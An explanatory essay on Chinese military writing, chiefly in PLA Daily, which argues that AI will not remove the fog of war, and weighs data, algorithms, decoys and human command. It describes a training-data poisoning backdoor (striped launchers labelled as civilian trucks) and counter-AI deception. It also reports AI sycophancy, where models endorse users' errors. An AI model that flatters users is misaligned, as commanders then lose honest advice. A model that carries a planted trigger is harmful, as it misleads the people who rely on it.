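# "The fog of war will not lift": the Chinese military argument that AI will not remove uncertainty from war

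## Fog, friction and the promise of a transparent battlefield

The fog of war (战争迷雾) is wartime uncertainty about the enemy, one's own forces and the course of events. Since the 1990s, some soldiers and military theorists have expected technology to clear it. They envision a "transparent battlefield", where enough sensors, fast networks and capable software would show a commander nearly everything that matters, nearly as it happens. A number of writers in China's military press disagree. They accept that artificial intelligence (AI), big data and dense sensor networks will change how armies fight, but argue that uncertainty will persist in new forms. Their argument has no known founding article, and each writer words it a little differently.

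Both camps draw on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831). Knowing what he meant by "fog" makes their disagreement easier to follow, because the word has come to cover several different problems, and better sensors solve some of them more easily than others.

### Friction and fog in Clausewitz

In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes simple actions difficult in a real war. He gave the example of a traveller who, towards evening, has two stages of his journey left, an easy trip of four or five leagues on a high road with post-horses. At the next station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to reach the following station despite its miserable lodgings, though nobody opposed him and nothing dramatic went wrong. An army faces more friction because it consists of individuals, and even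 the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, so that the battalion arrives too late.

A modern case follows the same pattern. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, an army officer, reconstructed the accident in *Friendly Fire*, and Schrage reviewed his findings in *War's Coming Digital Fog* (2001). The helicopters' identification transponder apparently did not work, and an experienced pilot misidentified them. The crew of the radar aircraft watching the area had seldom trained as a team, and the air force seldom included army helicopter flights in its mission plans. Snook found no villain and no catastrophic equipment failure. Schrage pointed out that the radar crew had just the kind of transparent airspace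 that enthusiasts for new technology were promising.

Fog is a narrower idea, but it covers more than a lack of information. Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war"; later readers made it out of his images. In one, three-quarters of what a commander must reckon with lies hidden in clouds of uncertainty. In another, commanders plan in a twilight which, like fog or moonshine, makes things look larger and stranger than they are. Clausewitz wrote that much of the information that reaches a commander is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful, and that frightened men multiply the errors as they pass them on. He also noticed that new information arrives piecemeal and keeps unsettling earlier decisions, so a commander can learn more and end up less certain. The historian Alan Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, concluded that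 the metaphor has less to do with a lack of information than with distortion and overload.

Missing information, chance and a reacting enemy are separate problems, and much of the later argument depends on which one a writer means. Suppose a commander plans to cross a river at night, unaware that an enemy brigade is in a wood on the far bank. This is missing information, and a drone could supply it. During the crossing, the bridge gives way under the fortieth vehicle, which is chance. The enemy brigade hears the crossing and reacts by falling back to a ridge with a better field of fire. No sensor could have reported that move the evening before, because the enemy commander had not yet decided on it.

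Clausewitz also listed the enemy's "living reaction" and the uncertainty of all data as separate reasons why war is hard to reduce to theory. He explained that the enemy's reaction is not only hard to estimate, but that two sides acting on each other will upset any regular plan. He therefore described war as a duel on an extensive scale and compared it to a match between two wrestlers. Beyerchen observed that wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight, and he called this kind of interaction the core cause of unpredictability in war.

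Beyerchen took a distinction between kinds of chance from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Some chance is statistical, like the scatter produced by many small independent causes, and anyone with enough data can calculate it. Another kind arises when a tiny cause grows into a large effect. A pendulum swinging over three equally strong magnets obeys Newton's laws, yet nobody can make it trace the same path twice, because an immeasurably small difference at the start produces a different path. Better instruments extend the forecast for such a system but cannot make it exact, because every measurement has limited precision.

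Clausewitz named danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance as the elements of the atmosphere in which war moves. Danger and exertion add to uncertainty because a frightened or tired officer can misread an accurate report.

### Two kinds of war and one newspaper

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, uses "informatized warfare" (信息化战争) for war organised around information networks and precision weapons. It expects this to be followed by "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), organised around AI and autonomous systems. China's 2015 defence white paper mentioned only informatized warfare, while the 2019 white paper added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon", according to Iida's *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). PLA authors disagree about how large a break this is. Li Shijiang and colleagues, at the PLA's National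 Defense University, compared it with the arrival of gunpowder and of the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA Army Infantry College, called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, took a position in between, arguing that the answer depends on how far AI develops. If intelligentized warfare is a continuation of informatized warfare, what armies learned about uncertainty in networked war should still apply.

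Much of this discussion runs in *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the PLA's official newspaper. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article there by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) about artificial general intelligence, says that the newspaper dates from 1956, that its readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police, and that its editors check the contents against military and party positions. Its Military Forum page (军事论坛) carries signed articles on military theory.

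A signed article on that page therefore shows what an author could argue to military readers with the editors' consent. It is not an order or doctrine, and it does not establish what the high command believes. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study by the American research organisation CNA, found that Chinese writings on the subject reflect a continuing debate about what AI will do to war. The newspaper also invited disagreement on its Military Forum page of 18 May 2021, with a column label that means roughly "contending views".

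Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so his views probably carry more weight than those of an unknown contributor. Even so, the translator saw no follow-up to the article's discussion of AGI as a possibly uncontrollable technology.

### The case for a transparent battlefield

The claim that these writers oppose took shape in the United States after the 1991 Gulf War. An article published by the Marine Corps Association later that decade described "extraordinary claims" that technology would let forces see and understand everything in the battlespace, and even eliminate fog and friction. Admiral Bill Owens, who commanded the US Sixth Fleet during the war and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the idea its best-known form. He wrote the introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (Libicki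 and Johnson, 1995), a collection from the US National Defense University, and around 2000 he published a book called *Lifting the Fog of War*.

Owens wanted battlefields with enough communications capacity for commanders to track their own people and the enemy's in real time. According to Schrage's review of the book, he also wanted joint training for the services and new command systems to improve coordination between them. These measures would address friction better than sensors alone, since several of the failures behind the Black Hawk accident were failures of coordination between two services.

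American critics attacked the premise early. In *Crack in the Foundation* (2003), H. R. McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel, called it an unfounded assumption on which the US military was building its future force. Barry Watts, in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (revised edition, 2004), asked whether friction had any technical solution. Schrage raised two objections that still matter. The first was that more communication can cause overload. In the Gulf War, practically everyone who needed a radio had one for the first time. When one of the first battles began, they all transmitted at once, and it took hours to sort out who could speak. The second was that people who share excellent data still disagree about what it means, as currency traders do when they look at the same prices and some buy while others sell.

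AI gives the optimists an answer to the first objection. The sensors and networks of the 1990s delivered more data to people who already could not read it all. AI software addresses that problem directly by sorting and comparing data and making forecasts. Iida cites the PLA theorist Dong Jianmin, who argued in 2019 that human brains and senses cannot keep up with so much fast-changing information, so decisions that commanders make alone come late and are of little use. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, added that machines are fast, precise and do not tire. That would remove exertion as a source of error, at least in the work that machines do.

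Li went furthest in a January 2019 article, which Brent Eastwood, a former US infantry officer, reported on the next month in *A Smarter Battlefield*, published in China Brief. Li's main idea was the "algorithm game" (算法博弈), in which the side with better algorithms can predict the battlefield situation quickly and accurately, choose the best way to fight and so win "before the war". Quantum computers would produce new plans as fast as the enemy changed its own. A "cloud brain" would link scattered units to one intelligent network, gather their information and, in Iida's summary, rebuild its connections after a cyberattack. Eastwood, rather than Li, linked these ideas to Clausewitz, interpreting them as an attempt to dispel the fog of war.

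The strongest case for the claim begins with many different sensors watching the same ground, so that one catches what another misses. Data fusion compares their reports to expose errors and merges them into a single picture. Algorithms then interpret that picture faster than any staff could, predict how it will change, and forecast the enemy's reaction so that it can be pre-empted. None of this has to be perfect, because Li wrote of an advantage for one party over another, and an army that sees half the battlefield will do well against one that sees a tenth. Two other Chinese researchers in Eastwood's report, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, expected each side to attack the other's perception and understanding as well, which widens the gap by reducing what the enemy can see and understand.

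This relative claim is much harder to refute than the promise of total clarity. Its weak point in 2019 was engineering. Eastwood found no concrete steps towards a working cloud brain in Li's article, and guessed that such a system might be many decades away. AI has moved quickly since, and that guess has held up less well than Schrage's second objection. An algorithm that returns a single recommendation can hide a disagreement about what the data mean without settling it.

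### Both claims in one article

Chinese authors often combine the promise of a transparent battlefield with the argument that uncertainty will remain. On 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu published an article in PLA Daily whose title translates as "Guard against the new challenges of intelligentized operations". They first describe sensors that outdo human perception, and reconnaissance systems that can precisely see through the battlefield in all its dimensions (精确立体透视多维战场). Networks then connect the scattered reports, check them against one another and interpret them. An advocate of the transparent battlefield could agree with all of this. But they head the passage with the claim that the course of fighting is hard to predict (作战进程难以预判), and end it by saying that how the situation develops will become harder and harder to foresee.

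Speed helps explain why a force can see the present well and still predict badly. The three authors estimate that the OODA loop, the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts, took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. They say that drones able to both find and strike a target brought it close to zero in the Nagorno-Karabakh fighting of 2020. They offer no method for these numbers, which are best taken as an illustration, but the reasoning holds without them. If both sides can act on what they see within minutes, an accurate picture goes out of date within minutes, and the commander has less time to think about what comes next. Sensors can supply missing information, but they can't stop the enemy from reacting and changing what there is to see.

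That reading does not work for the whole article. Further down, the article lists incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries of the confrontation and unclear rules of engagement among the conditions under which commanders will have to decide. Incomplete intelligence is missing information, which the sensors were supposed to supply. The last part goes further and warns that AI on the battlefield may itself produce unprecedented uncertainty.

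Li, Zhang and Cao never explain how a commander who can see through the whole battlefield could be short of intelligence about it. Perhaps their opening describes what the equipment can do when it works, and the rest describes what commanders should expect when an opponent has similar equipment and interferes with theirs. They mention data deception and other methods of fighting an intelligent force, which fits this reading. Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao, writing on the same newspaper page, thought along similar lines. They assumed that any force exposed on the battlefield would be found and destroyed, and advised using decoys, camouflage and dispersal. They cited Kosovo, where they said Yugoslav forces hid in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of their combat strength through 78 days of NATO bombing.

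## How uncertainty survives: data, algorithms and the enemy

The 2021 article describes a commander who can see through the battlefield and still lacks intelligence about it. This is less puzzling if some of the missing knowledge is about the machines themselves. PLA Daily came close to this view on 5 November 2026 in *Seeing Through the Uncertainty of Intelligentized Command* (透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性, 2026). According to this article, wider sensing, faster computing and more precise action have greatly increased the "transparency" of the battlefield, but technology has not "expelled" (逐出) uncertainty from command and has instead embedded it, less visibly than before, in every link of the command chain.

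This claim goes further than saying that some fog remains. A commander with a torn map can see where the holes are. But if software has assembled a complete-looking map from thousands of reports, the commander may not know which parts are guesses, and so makes no allowance for them.

How far the claim holds depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In *Managing the Risks of Intelligentization* (管控好智能化风险, 2020), a short article on the Military Forum page, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote that reliability is not only a matter of system design, because war is competitive and each side will routinely try to break into and damage the other's systems. Engineers may be able to remove a design fault permanently, but an opponent can respond to each repair, so this source of uncertainty may last as long as the war does.

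### Too many reports, and some false ones

In *Understanding the Transformation of Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare* (理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革, 2026), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng compare the work of past commanders, who had too few reports, to a jigsaw puzzle with missing pieces. They argue that intelligentized warfare produces too much information, so the main task becomes "noise reduction" (降噪). Algorithms rate each report for reliability and timeliness, pick out what matters by looking for linked features, abnormal readings and meaning, and discard the rest. Commanders then receive filtered and ranked information instead of raw data.

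Zhang and Meng count this as progress, and they are right about the volume of data, because overload is probably the easiest source of uncertainty in the chain to remove.

Making a filter stricter lets less junk through but drops more true reports. Suppose thirty reports describe a quiet harbour and one describes ships loading ammunition at night. Software that rates reports partly by how well they agree will give the ammunition report a lower rating. That report may be a mistake, or it may be the only accurate one. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, for instance by requesting a satellite image of the harbour. But an enemy planning a surprise attack will try to make the harbour look quiet, and an officer who receives only the filtered reports may never learn that the ammunition report existed.

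An enemy who knows that the filter favours signs that agree can also produce radio traffic, tyre tracks and heat sources that all point to the same empty wood. *A Dialectical View of Precise Command* (辩证看待精确指挥, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, 2026) says that both the flood of information and confrontation with the enemy may create new forms of fog. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a similar worry among American officials, who think the information environment is already "much less transparent" than it was and that AI will make it worse. Software for detecting forgeries and software for making them will both improve.

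### What an algorithm has learned

PLA Daily returned to the subject in December 2026 with *How Command Competence Should Meet the Challenge of Algorithms* (作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战, 2026). The article says algorithms are good at calculating quickly, recognizing patterns and processing huge amounts of information, while humans are good at understanding complex situations. Pattern recognition works best when the new case resembles the old ones. A program trained on pictures of missile launchers in a desert may have learned the shape of the launcher or something about the sand, and its users won't find out which until it has to identify a launcher in snow.

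Engineers can fix that one by collecting pictures of launchers in snow, but they can't collect pictures of a vehicle that the enemy has never taken out of its shed. Armies keep some equipment and tactics secret for this reason, so the opening days of a war are likely to contain things that no training data covered. Better AI can't stop an enemy from preparing something new, but it helps. A program that generalises well needs fewer examples, and one that measures its own uncertainty can flag a strange object for a person to examine.

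Deliberately corrupted data is a separate danger. Xu and Yang warned that algorithms based on big data remain fragile in the face of "toxic data" (有毒数据). In a poisoning attack, the enemy slips misleading examples into the data from which a program learns. It might add a few hundred pictures of trucks with a white stripe on the roof, all labelled civilian. The trained program would perform normally in tests, because nobody would test it with striped launchers. Months later, the enemy could paint white stripes on its launchers, and the program would take them for civilian trucks. Retraining on clean data removes the fault once someone discovers it, and an army that controls where its data come from is harder to poison, but the enemy still has an incentive to try again.

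Opacity makes all of these faults harder to find. Zhang and Meng write with approval that deep learning can discover hidden connections in data that people would hardly notice, extending battlefield knowledge from what people can understand (看得懂) to what machines can calculate (算得出). This is an advantage if the connections are sound, but an officer can't check the result by looking at the same evidence. An experienced analyst who says that a convoy looks wrong can usually point to a reason, such as the spacing of the vehicles. If a program gives the same warning because of a faint correlation among four hundred variables, the officer can only trust it or ignore it.

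Opacity looks like the most fixable of the problems with algorithms. Nothing about war requires software to be hard to interpret, and researchers may find ways to show which evidence produced a given answer. But even an answer that can be explained may be wrong if the evidence came from a decoy.

### Chance without an enemy

Some uncertainty would remain even with sound algorithms and no opponent. In an article beside Xu and Yang's, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang (2020) discussed why military simulations so often miss the real result. One cause is errors in the data, scenario or model, which people can correct. The other is that the outcomes of complex military problems are scattered at random over a wide range, so a single run, or even the average of many runs, can be far from what happens. Hu and Wang call this randomness inherent and say it cannot be eliminated.

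Suppose a thousand runs of a simulated assault give losses of 5 to 60 vehicles, averaging 25. If the model is good, that range is useful, and a commander might postpone the assault because of it. But the army will carry out the real assault only once, and the simulation cannot show which run it will resemble. Hu and Wang therefore recommend using simulations to find weaknesses in a plan and understand how a battle works, and advise against using them to predict the result.

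They may separate error from randomness too sharply. Better instruments and computers have extended useful weather forecasts by days, and part of what looks like inherent randomness in a simulated battle is probably ignorance that more data would reduce. Their complaint that computers need people to define every dimension of a problem in advance is also dated, because today's AI models handle loosely defined problems much better than the simulation software of 2020 did. Neither point makes exact prediction possible, but AI can narrow the range of possible outcomes and run far more simulations to map it.

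A third article on that newspaper page was more hopeful about planning wars in advance. Liu Weiqi (2020) wanted the PLA to predict the form of future wars scientifically, and pointed out that the United States and its allies had repeatedly designed and rehearsed the Gulf War and the Iraq War beforehand so that they could fight to a plan. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because planners can improve a plan by rehearsing it and still not know how the war will end. But Iraq is an awkward example for Liu, because the 2003 invasion took weeks and was followed by an insurgency that lasted years.

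### When several systems meet

Xu and Yang expected AI systems deployed by many parties to make the battlefield more complicated. Conflicts between the systems' ways of analysing what they detect (解析力冲突) would make them even more fragile and raise the chance of accidents and mistakes.

Xu and Yang do not describe such a conflict, but one could arise if an air force program classified an approaching drone as friendly because of its flight path, while a navy program classified it as hostile because its transponder was silent. Both programs may be working as designed, but the ship still has only seconds to decide whether to fire. This would repeat the Black Hawk accident with software in place of some of the people. Better engineering can remove most of this problem through shared data standards, joint tests and a rule for what happens when two programs disagree. The work is tedious and crosses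 service boundaries, but no enemy is obstructing it.

The difficulty is greater when opposing systems react to each other. Suppose one side's reconnaissance drone flies close to the other's coast. The coastal defence program treats the approach as a possible attack and switches on more radars. The drone owners' program treats the radars as preparation to fire and recommends jamming them. The jamming then looks like the start of an attack. Xu and Yang warned that uncrewed aircraft, submarines and autonomous software blur the boundary between reconnaissance and attack, so an opponent might mistake one for the other. They also expected faster decisions to leave less time to respond, which strengthens the temptation to strike first.

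Neither side can test for this beforehand, because neither will give its software to the other. Each can build a model of the opposing system, but the model will be partly guesswork, and an update to the real system may suddenly make it obsolete. Agreements between the two governments could help, for example by keeping certain drones away from certain coasts. Better AI on one side alone could make that side's program more cautious, but a cautious program is slower, and speed was a large part of the reason for having the program.

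Xu and Yang also explain why armies may go to war with faults that they could have removed. They describe AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off waiting until the technology is robust and predictable, but no great power dares to wait because a rival might not. If they are right, engineers could fix the "removable" faults with enough time, but competition may not allow them that time.

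### An enemy who studies the software

The PLA itself trains to exploit these weaknesses, under the name "counter-AI warfare". Defense One (2025), an American defence news site, reported that its troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed an opponent junk or poisoned data, and swamp its computers with noise. The report traces the concept to a May 2025 article in a PLA Daily series on intelligentized warfare. That article named data, algorithms and computing power as the targets and argued that attacking all three together is the most reliable way to "break intelligence".

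CNA found that Chinese writers also treat data, algorithms and computing power as the foundation of intelligentized warfare, so the method attacks that foundation. Combining the attacks makes sense because each defence depends on the others. An army that suspects false data can cross-check it, but that takes computing power, which noise uses up. The concept is also some evidence that the argument about lasting fog is more than rhetoric, because an army that believed AI would make the battlefield transparent for everyone would have little reason to train soldiers to fool AI.

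Decoys are the simplest of these methods. A January 2026 Chinese article on AI in electronic warfare, which Chinascope summarised in English, describes opponents wasting firepower on decoys while the real forces exploit gaps in their defences. It also recommends AI-generated decoys as a countermeasure.

A hypothetical example, with numbers not taken from these writers, illustrates the effect. Sensors detect 1,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers. A classifier, a program that sorts objects into types, correctly flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. On average it flags 47.5 launchers (95 per cent of 50) and 47.5 other objects (5 per cent of 950). The classifier is right about 95 per cent of the objects, but only half of those it flags are launchers, because other objects outnumber launchers nineteen to one.

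If 200 of those 950 other objects are decoys that fool the classifier 60 per cent of the time, they produce 120 false alarms. The remaining 750 objects produce another 37.5. The classifier then raises 205 alarms in total, of which about 23 per cent are true.

Engineers could cut the rate of false alarms on ordinary objects from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Or they could add a second sensor, with the original error rates, to check every object the first one flagged, and count only objects flagged twice as alarms. The table assumes that the two sensors make independent mistakes about ordinary objects and launchers, but that any decoy that fools the first also fools the second.

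| Case | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| No decoys, fewer false alarms on ordinary objects | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| No decoys, second sensor | 45.1 | 2.4 | 95% |
| 200 decoys | 47.5 | 157.5 | 23% |
| 200 decoys, fewer false alarms on ordinary objects | 47.5 | 127.5 | 27% |
| 200 decoys, second sensor | 45.1 | 121.9 | 27% |

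Both remedies work very well against ordinary clutter but hardly at all against the decoys. The second sensor's failure matters more, because the argument for the transparent battlefield relies on using many sensors to catch one another's mistakes, which works when those mistakes are independent. A decoy with the right shape, heat and radar reflection fools the sensors together, and their agreement then looks like confirmation that the target is real.

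The example also shows the limits of the pessimistic argument. Even with the decoys, an object that the classifier flags is more than four times as likely to be a launcher as one picked at random, so the classifier is still useful. If engineers retrain it until the decoys fool it only 10 per cent of the time, the share of true alarms recovers to about 45 per cent. The enemy would then need 1,200 decoys instead of 200 to push that share back down to 23 per cent, or would have to build better ones. A rich and inventive enemy might do that within weeks, while a poor one might never manage it. This kind of uncertainty therefore lasts as long as there is an opponent, but its extent depends on the opponent's resources.

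In the United States, Hughes (2020) similarly argued in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* that the fog of war is here to stay and that AI may make it worse. The strongest argument that it will stay is that the enemy makes choices, which Clausewitz discussed as "living reaction". Even a perfect classifier that found all 50 launchers would not reveal whether their crews will fire tonight. Zhang and Meng acknowledge this difficulty, writing that the best overall solution keeps changing in a dynamic confrontation. But they also suggest that algorithms could help address it by extracting an opposing commander's personal habits from large volumes of intercepted communications.

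That could work well against a commander who has habits. Suppose an attacker must cross one of two bridges and the defender can hold only one. If the attacker picks the northern bridge seven times out of ten, software that has learned this lets the defender guess right 70 per cent of the time. An attacker who suspects this can toss a coin instead. The defender will then be right half the time, however good the software, unless he learns how the coin fell, and the attacker can delay the toss until the last hour. In practice, few commanders have two equally good bridges, and people are poor at behaving randomly, so prediction will often beat guesswork. Sensors may also rule out a bridge with no vehicles near it, unless the attacker has parked decoys there.

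## What commanders are told to do about it

A defender who can't tell which of two bridges an attacker will use still has to send his troops to one of them. The PLA Daily writers who expect this kind of uncertainty to last mostly advise officers on how far to rely on data and which decisions a person should still make. They do not tell officers to distrust data or slow down.

### Precise command and its limits

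"Precise command" (精确指挥) means using detailed data to control forces, targets and timing closely. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, writing in PLA Daily on 21 June 2026, say that better information and decision software have made the idea popular. They accept the idea but warn that an officer who interprets "precise" mechanically or absolutely risks bad decisions and rigid tactics. They apply this warning to information, control over subordinates and time.

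Commanders should use every technical means to get more detailed and accurate information. But Zhu and Cai expect it to be only as precise as current technology and a commander's ability to find things out allow, and some ambiguity will remain. Officers should therefore practise deciding with incomplete information instead of waiting until everything is clear, because an opportunity may last only moments.

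Suppose a drone finds forty enemy trucks queuing at a ford. A second pass would show whether they carry ammunition or food, but it would take half an hour, and by then the trucks will have crossed. The advice to act early suits this case, but it would be terrible if the trucks might belong to refugees. Zhu and Cai give no rule for telling when a commander knows enough, which depends on what another report could change and what would be lost by waiting for it.

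Better networks can tempt a general who is watching a platoon's video feed to command the platoon directly. Zhu and Cai warn against this. They want commanders to keep firm control of the most important forces and points, so that the plan's intent survives, without getting stuck in local details or suppressing the initiative of junior commanders working within their assigned tasks. How closely a commander controls a unit should depend on the mission, the complexity of the battlefield and the ability of the subordinates.

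Lasting uncertainty makes this advice more important, since the officer on the spot may see something that the software filtered out, and the enemy may cut the link to headquarters. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng describe soldiers, drones and command posts as nodes that can each observe and judge, so that the rest keep working if the enemy destroys a command post. But PLA writers recommend only limited independence. An October 2026 article in PLA Daily on "flexible command" (柔性指挥) favoured "dynamic delegation" (动态授权), but only if command remained centralised and unified. If this means that superiors extend and withdraw authority as a battle develops, it needs a working network, but junior officers need the authority most when the network is down.

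They also need to believe that they can survive an honest mistake. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), a professor of international relations, reports that five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, were gone by January 2026. Lim describes the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts human commanders. An officer who has watched superiors disappear probably has good reason to wait for one more report, or for an order, whatever the newspaper recommends.

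Zhu and Cai accept that commanders will plan phases and deadlines in finer detail, but insist that reconnaissance, decision, movement, strikes and supply must fit together. Speed should serve the aim of the whole operation, and sometimes the commander should slow down. Friction also disrupts a tight timetable more easily. If artillery is due to stop firing at 06:10 so that infantry can advance at 06:11, a muddy road that delays the infantry by ten minutes gives the defenders ten minutes to recover. A looser plan, in which the guns stop when the infantry report that they are ready, is less precise but handles such delays better.

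### Choosing a plan without knowing what the enemy will do

In their article of 24 November 2026, Zhang and Meng say commanders should stop insisting on the best plan (最优解) and settle for a satisfactory one (满意解). They say commanders in the past faced fewer variables and could usually pick the best of several plans by experience. This makes past command sound easier than it was, as Clausewitz's writing on false reports shows, but their procedure does not depend on that claim. Software quickly lists the possible plans and estimates each one's chance of success and its cost, and the commander chooses the most adaptable.

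They also want commanders to estimate the probabilities of several enemy actions instead of predicting just one, and to place forces accordingly. For example, a commander might hold back a reserve instead of sending every brigade to the valley the enemy is most likely to use.

A hypothetical example, with numbers not taken from Zhang and Meng, shows the difference this makes. A commander has two plans, and the enemy may or may not defend the coast road.

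| Plan | Chance of success if the enemy does X | Chance of success if not | Overall chance if X is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 63% |

X is the more likely action, so a commander who plans only for the most likely case will choose A, which succeeds against X 90 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for B. Weighting both cases by their likelihood favours B, which succeeds 63 per cent of the time overall (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 60), compared with 62 per cent for A (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20).

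One percentage point is a small margin, though. The plans break even when X has a chance of about 61.5 per cent, and no intelligence staff can reliably tell 60 per cent from 62. The plans differ more in how much they depend on the forecast. If the true chance of X is 40 per cent, A's success rate drops to 48 per cent, while B's drops only to 62. If it is 80 per cent, A's rises to 76 and B's to 64. A commander with no reason to think the estimate is too high rather than too low can expect about the same average success rate from either plan.

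With these numbers, an enemy who thinks will try to avoid X whichever plan he faces, because X makes both A and B more likely to succeed. A forecast that X is 60 per cent likely therefore needs an explanation, such as a fuel shortage that leaves the enemy no alternative. If there is none, the enemy may have planted the signs that point to X, and B is much safer.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how much a commander gains by waiting for better information, which Zhu and Cai left open. If he knew for certain what the enemy would do, he would use A against X and B otherwise, and succeed 78 per cent of the time. With a report that is right four times out of five, he would succeed about 72 per cent of the time, about nine points more than the 63 per cent he would get by choosing B without a report. Certainty would add only about six more points. If the enemy will use the extra hours to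 dig in, and that lowers the attacker's chance of success by more than six points, the commander should act on the imperfect report.

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the probabilities. Zhang and Meng expect AI to do it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They predict that the side with more accurate estimates, and more calm in acting on them, will have the advantage. That is plausible, but the accuracy of the estimates is hard to check before a war. A weather forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance of rain hundreds of times a year can count how often it rained. An army has few chances to test its estimates on a real enemy. It can count results from exercises, but the opponent there is usually another part of the same army.

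### What the machine should not decide

Zhang and Meng's slogan for dividing the work between people and AI is "the human brain handles quality, the machine handles quantity" (人脑定性、机器定量). AI does the heavy analysis, while people concentrate on strategic judgement, weighing values and creative thinking. In the example of the two plans, software might supply every number in the table, but a person would still have to decide what counts as success and how many lives it is worth.

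An article on command and algorithms, which People's Daily's website republished from PLA Daily on 3 December 2026, defends human judgement by citing people's grasp of complex situations, their insight into the nature of war, their value judgements and their ultimate responsibility. A machine might come to match the grasp and the insight, but an army can court-martial an officer and has no comparable way to hold a program responsible.

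A PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 gave more reasons to keep the final decision with a person, according to *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a South China Morning Post report reprinted by The Star. The article argued that AI lacks self-awareness, cannot reflect on its actions and cannot take responsibility for them. AI also works within set boundaries and rarely produces anything original, while human commanders adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. It added that human control guards against errors hidden inside a "black box".

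The point about originality is now the least convincing, since current AI models produce ideas their makers did not put there. The black-box argument is better but incomplete, since an officer can hardly check what an opaque program has done. The 2024 article cited missile defence, where operators typically make the final decision to ensure accountability. But an operator with a few seconds to approve an interception can be accountable for it without being able to check the software's reasoning.

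The article's preferred arrangement, "humans plan and AI executes", fits poorly with its argument that uncertainty will last. If, as PLA Daily put it in November 2026, uncertainty runs through every link of the command chain, it affects execution too. Plans go wrong when the enemy reacts, and the machine is then left carrying out an outdated plan. Either people must be able to step in during the fighting, which takes time, or the machine must be good at handling surprises, which the article denies that it is.

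AI can also mislead commanders by agreeing with them too readily. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a PLA Daily article about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to cater to users' preferences even when that means endorsing blatant errors. The article called this a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems. Sycophancy is a good reason to distrust AI advice, but putting a human in charge does not remove it, because the model adapts its advice to that person's preferences.

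Zhang and Meng recommend that a commander give the system his first intuition to analyse, and expect that it may contradict him or suggest a plan he had not considered. A sycophantic model would be more likely to find evidence that he was right than to contradict him. The commander would reduce this risk by asking for the system's assessment before revealing his own, or by giving two copies of the system opposite opinions and checking whether each agrees with the one it was given.

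Soldiers get a simpler version of the lesson. In August 2026, PLA Daily described a role play staged by a company in the 77th Group Army. The company held it after its political instructor, Lin, overheard soldiers asking why they would need a company commander if AI could direct battles. In the scenario, exhausted soldiers on a mountain march asked for ten minutes' rest. The "AI company commander" read their physiological data, judged that they had not reached their limit and ordered them to keep going. Lin, playing the human commander, halted the march for a few minutes and told them about Chinese troops who fought their way to Samso-ri in the Korean War.

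Lin's explanation was that the men's bodies could go on but their minds were tired, which the sensors did not measure. The exercise shows very little about AI, however, because the rules required the AI to follow a preset algorithm and it used only bodily readings. A current AI model that also received the soldiers' complaints might have recommended a rest too. The soldiers' other objections, that a machine will never tuck in a sleeping soldier's blanket or step forward to take responsibility in a crisis, concern leadership more than judgement.

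### Evidence about AI, or doctrine about people?

The lesson of the role play was also what Chinese military doctrine would predict. CNA surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and found that many writers seemed to draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that weapons are important in war but that people decide it. One surveyed article held that "humans as the leading factor of war will never change" however intelligent combat robots become, a claim that, as worded, no discovery about AI could count against.

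Some writers in CNA's survey pointed out that people will still have to invent, build and manage intelligent weapons. That is true of every weapon and does not show who should make decisions in battle. Others argued that war remains a conflict between people and aims to influence a human enemy. Even so, a machine might be better at choosing how to do that. A third argument was that machines cannot match human ingenuity, creativity and flexibility. Unlike the first two, this argument depends on what AI can do, so progress in AI can weaken it.

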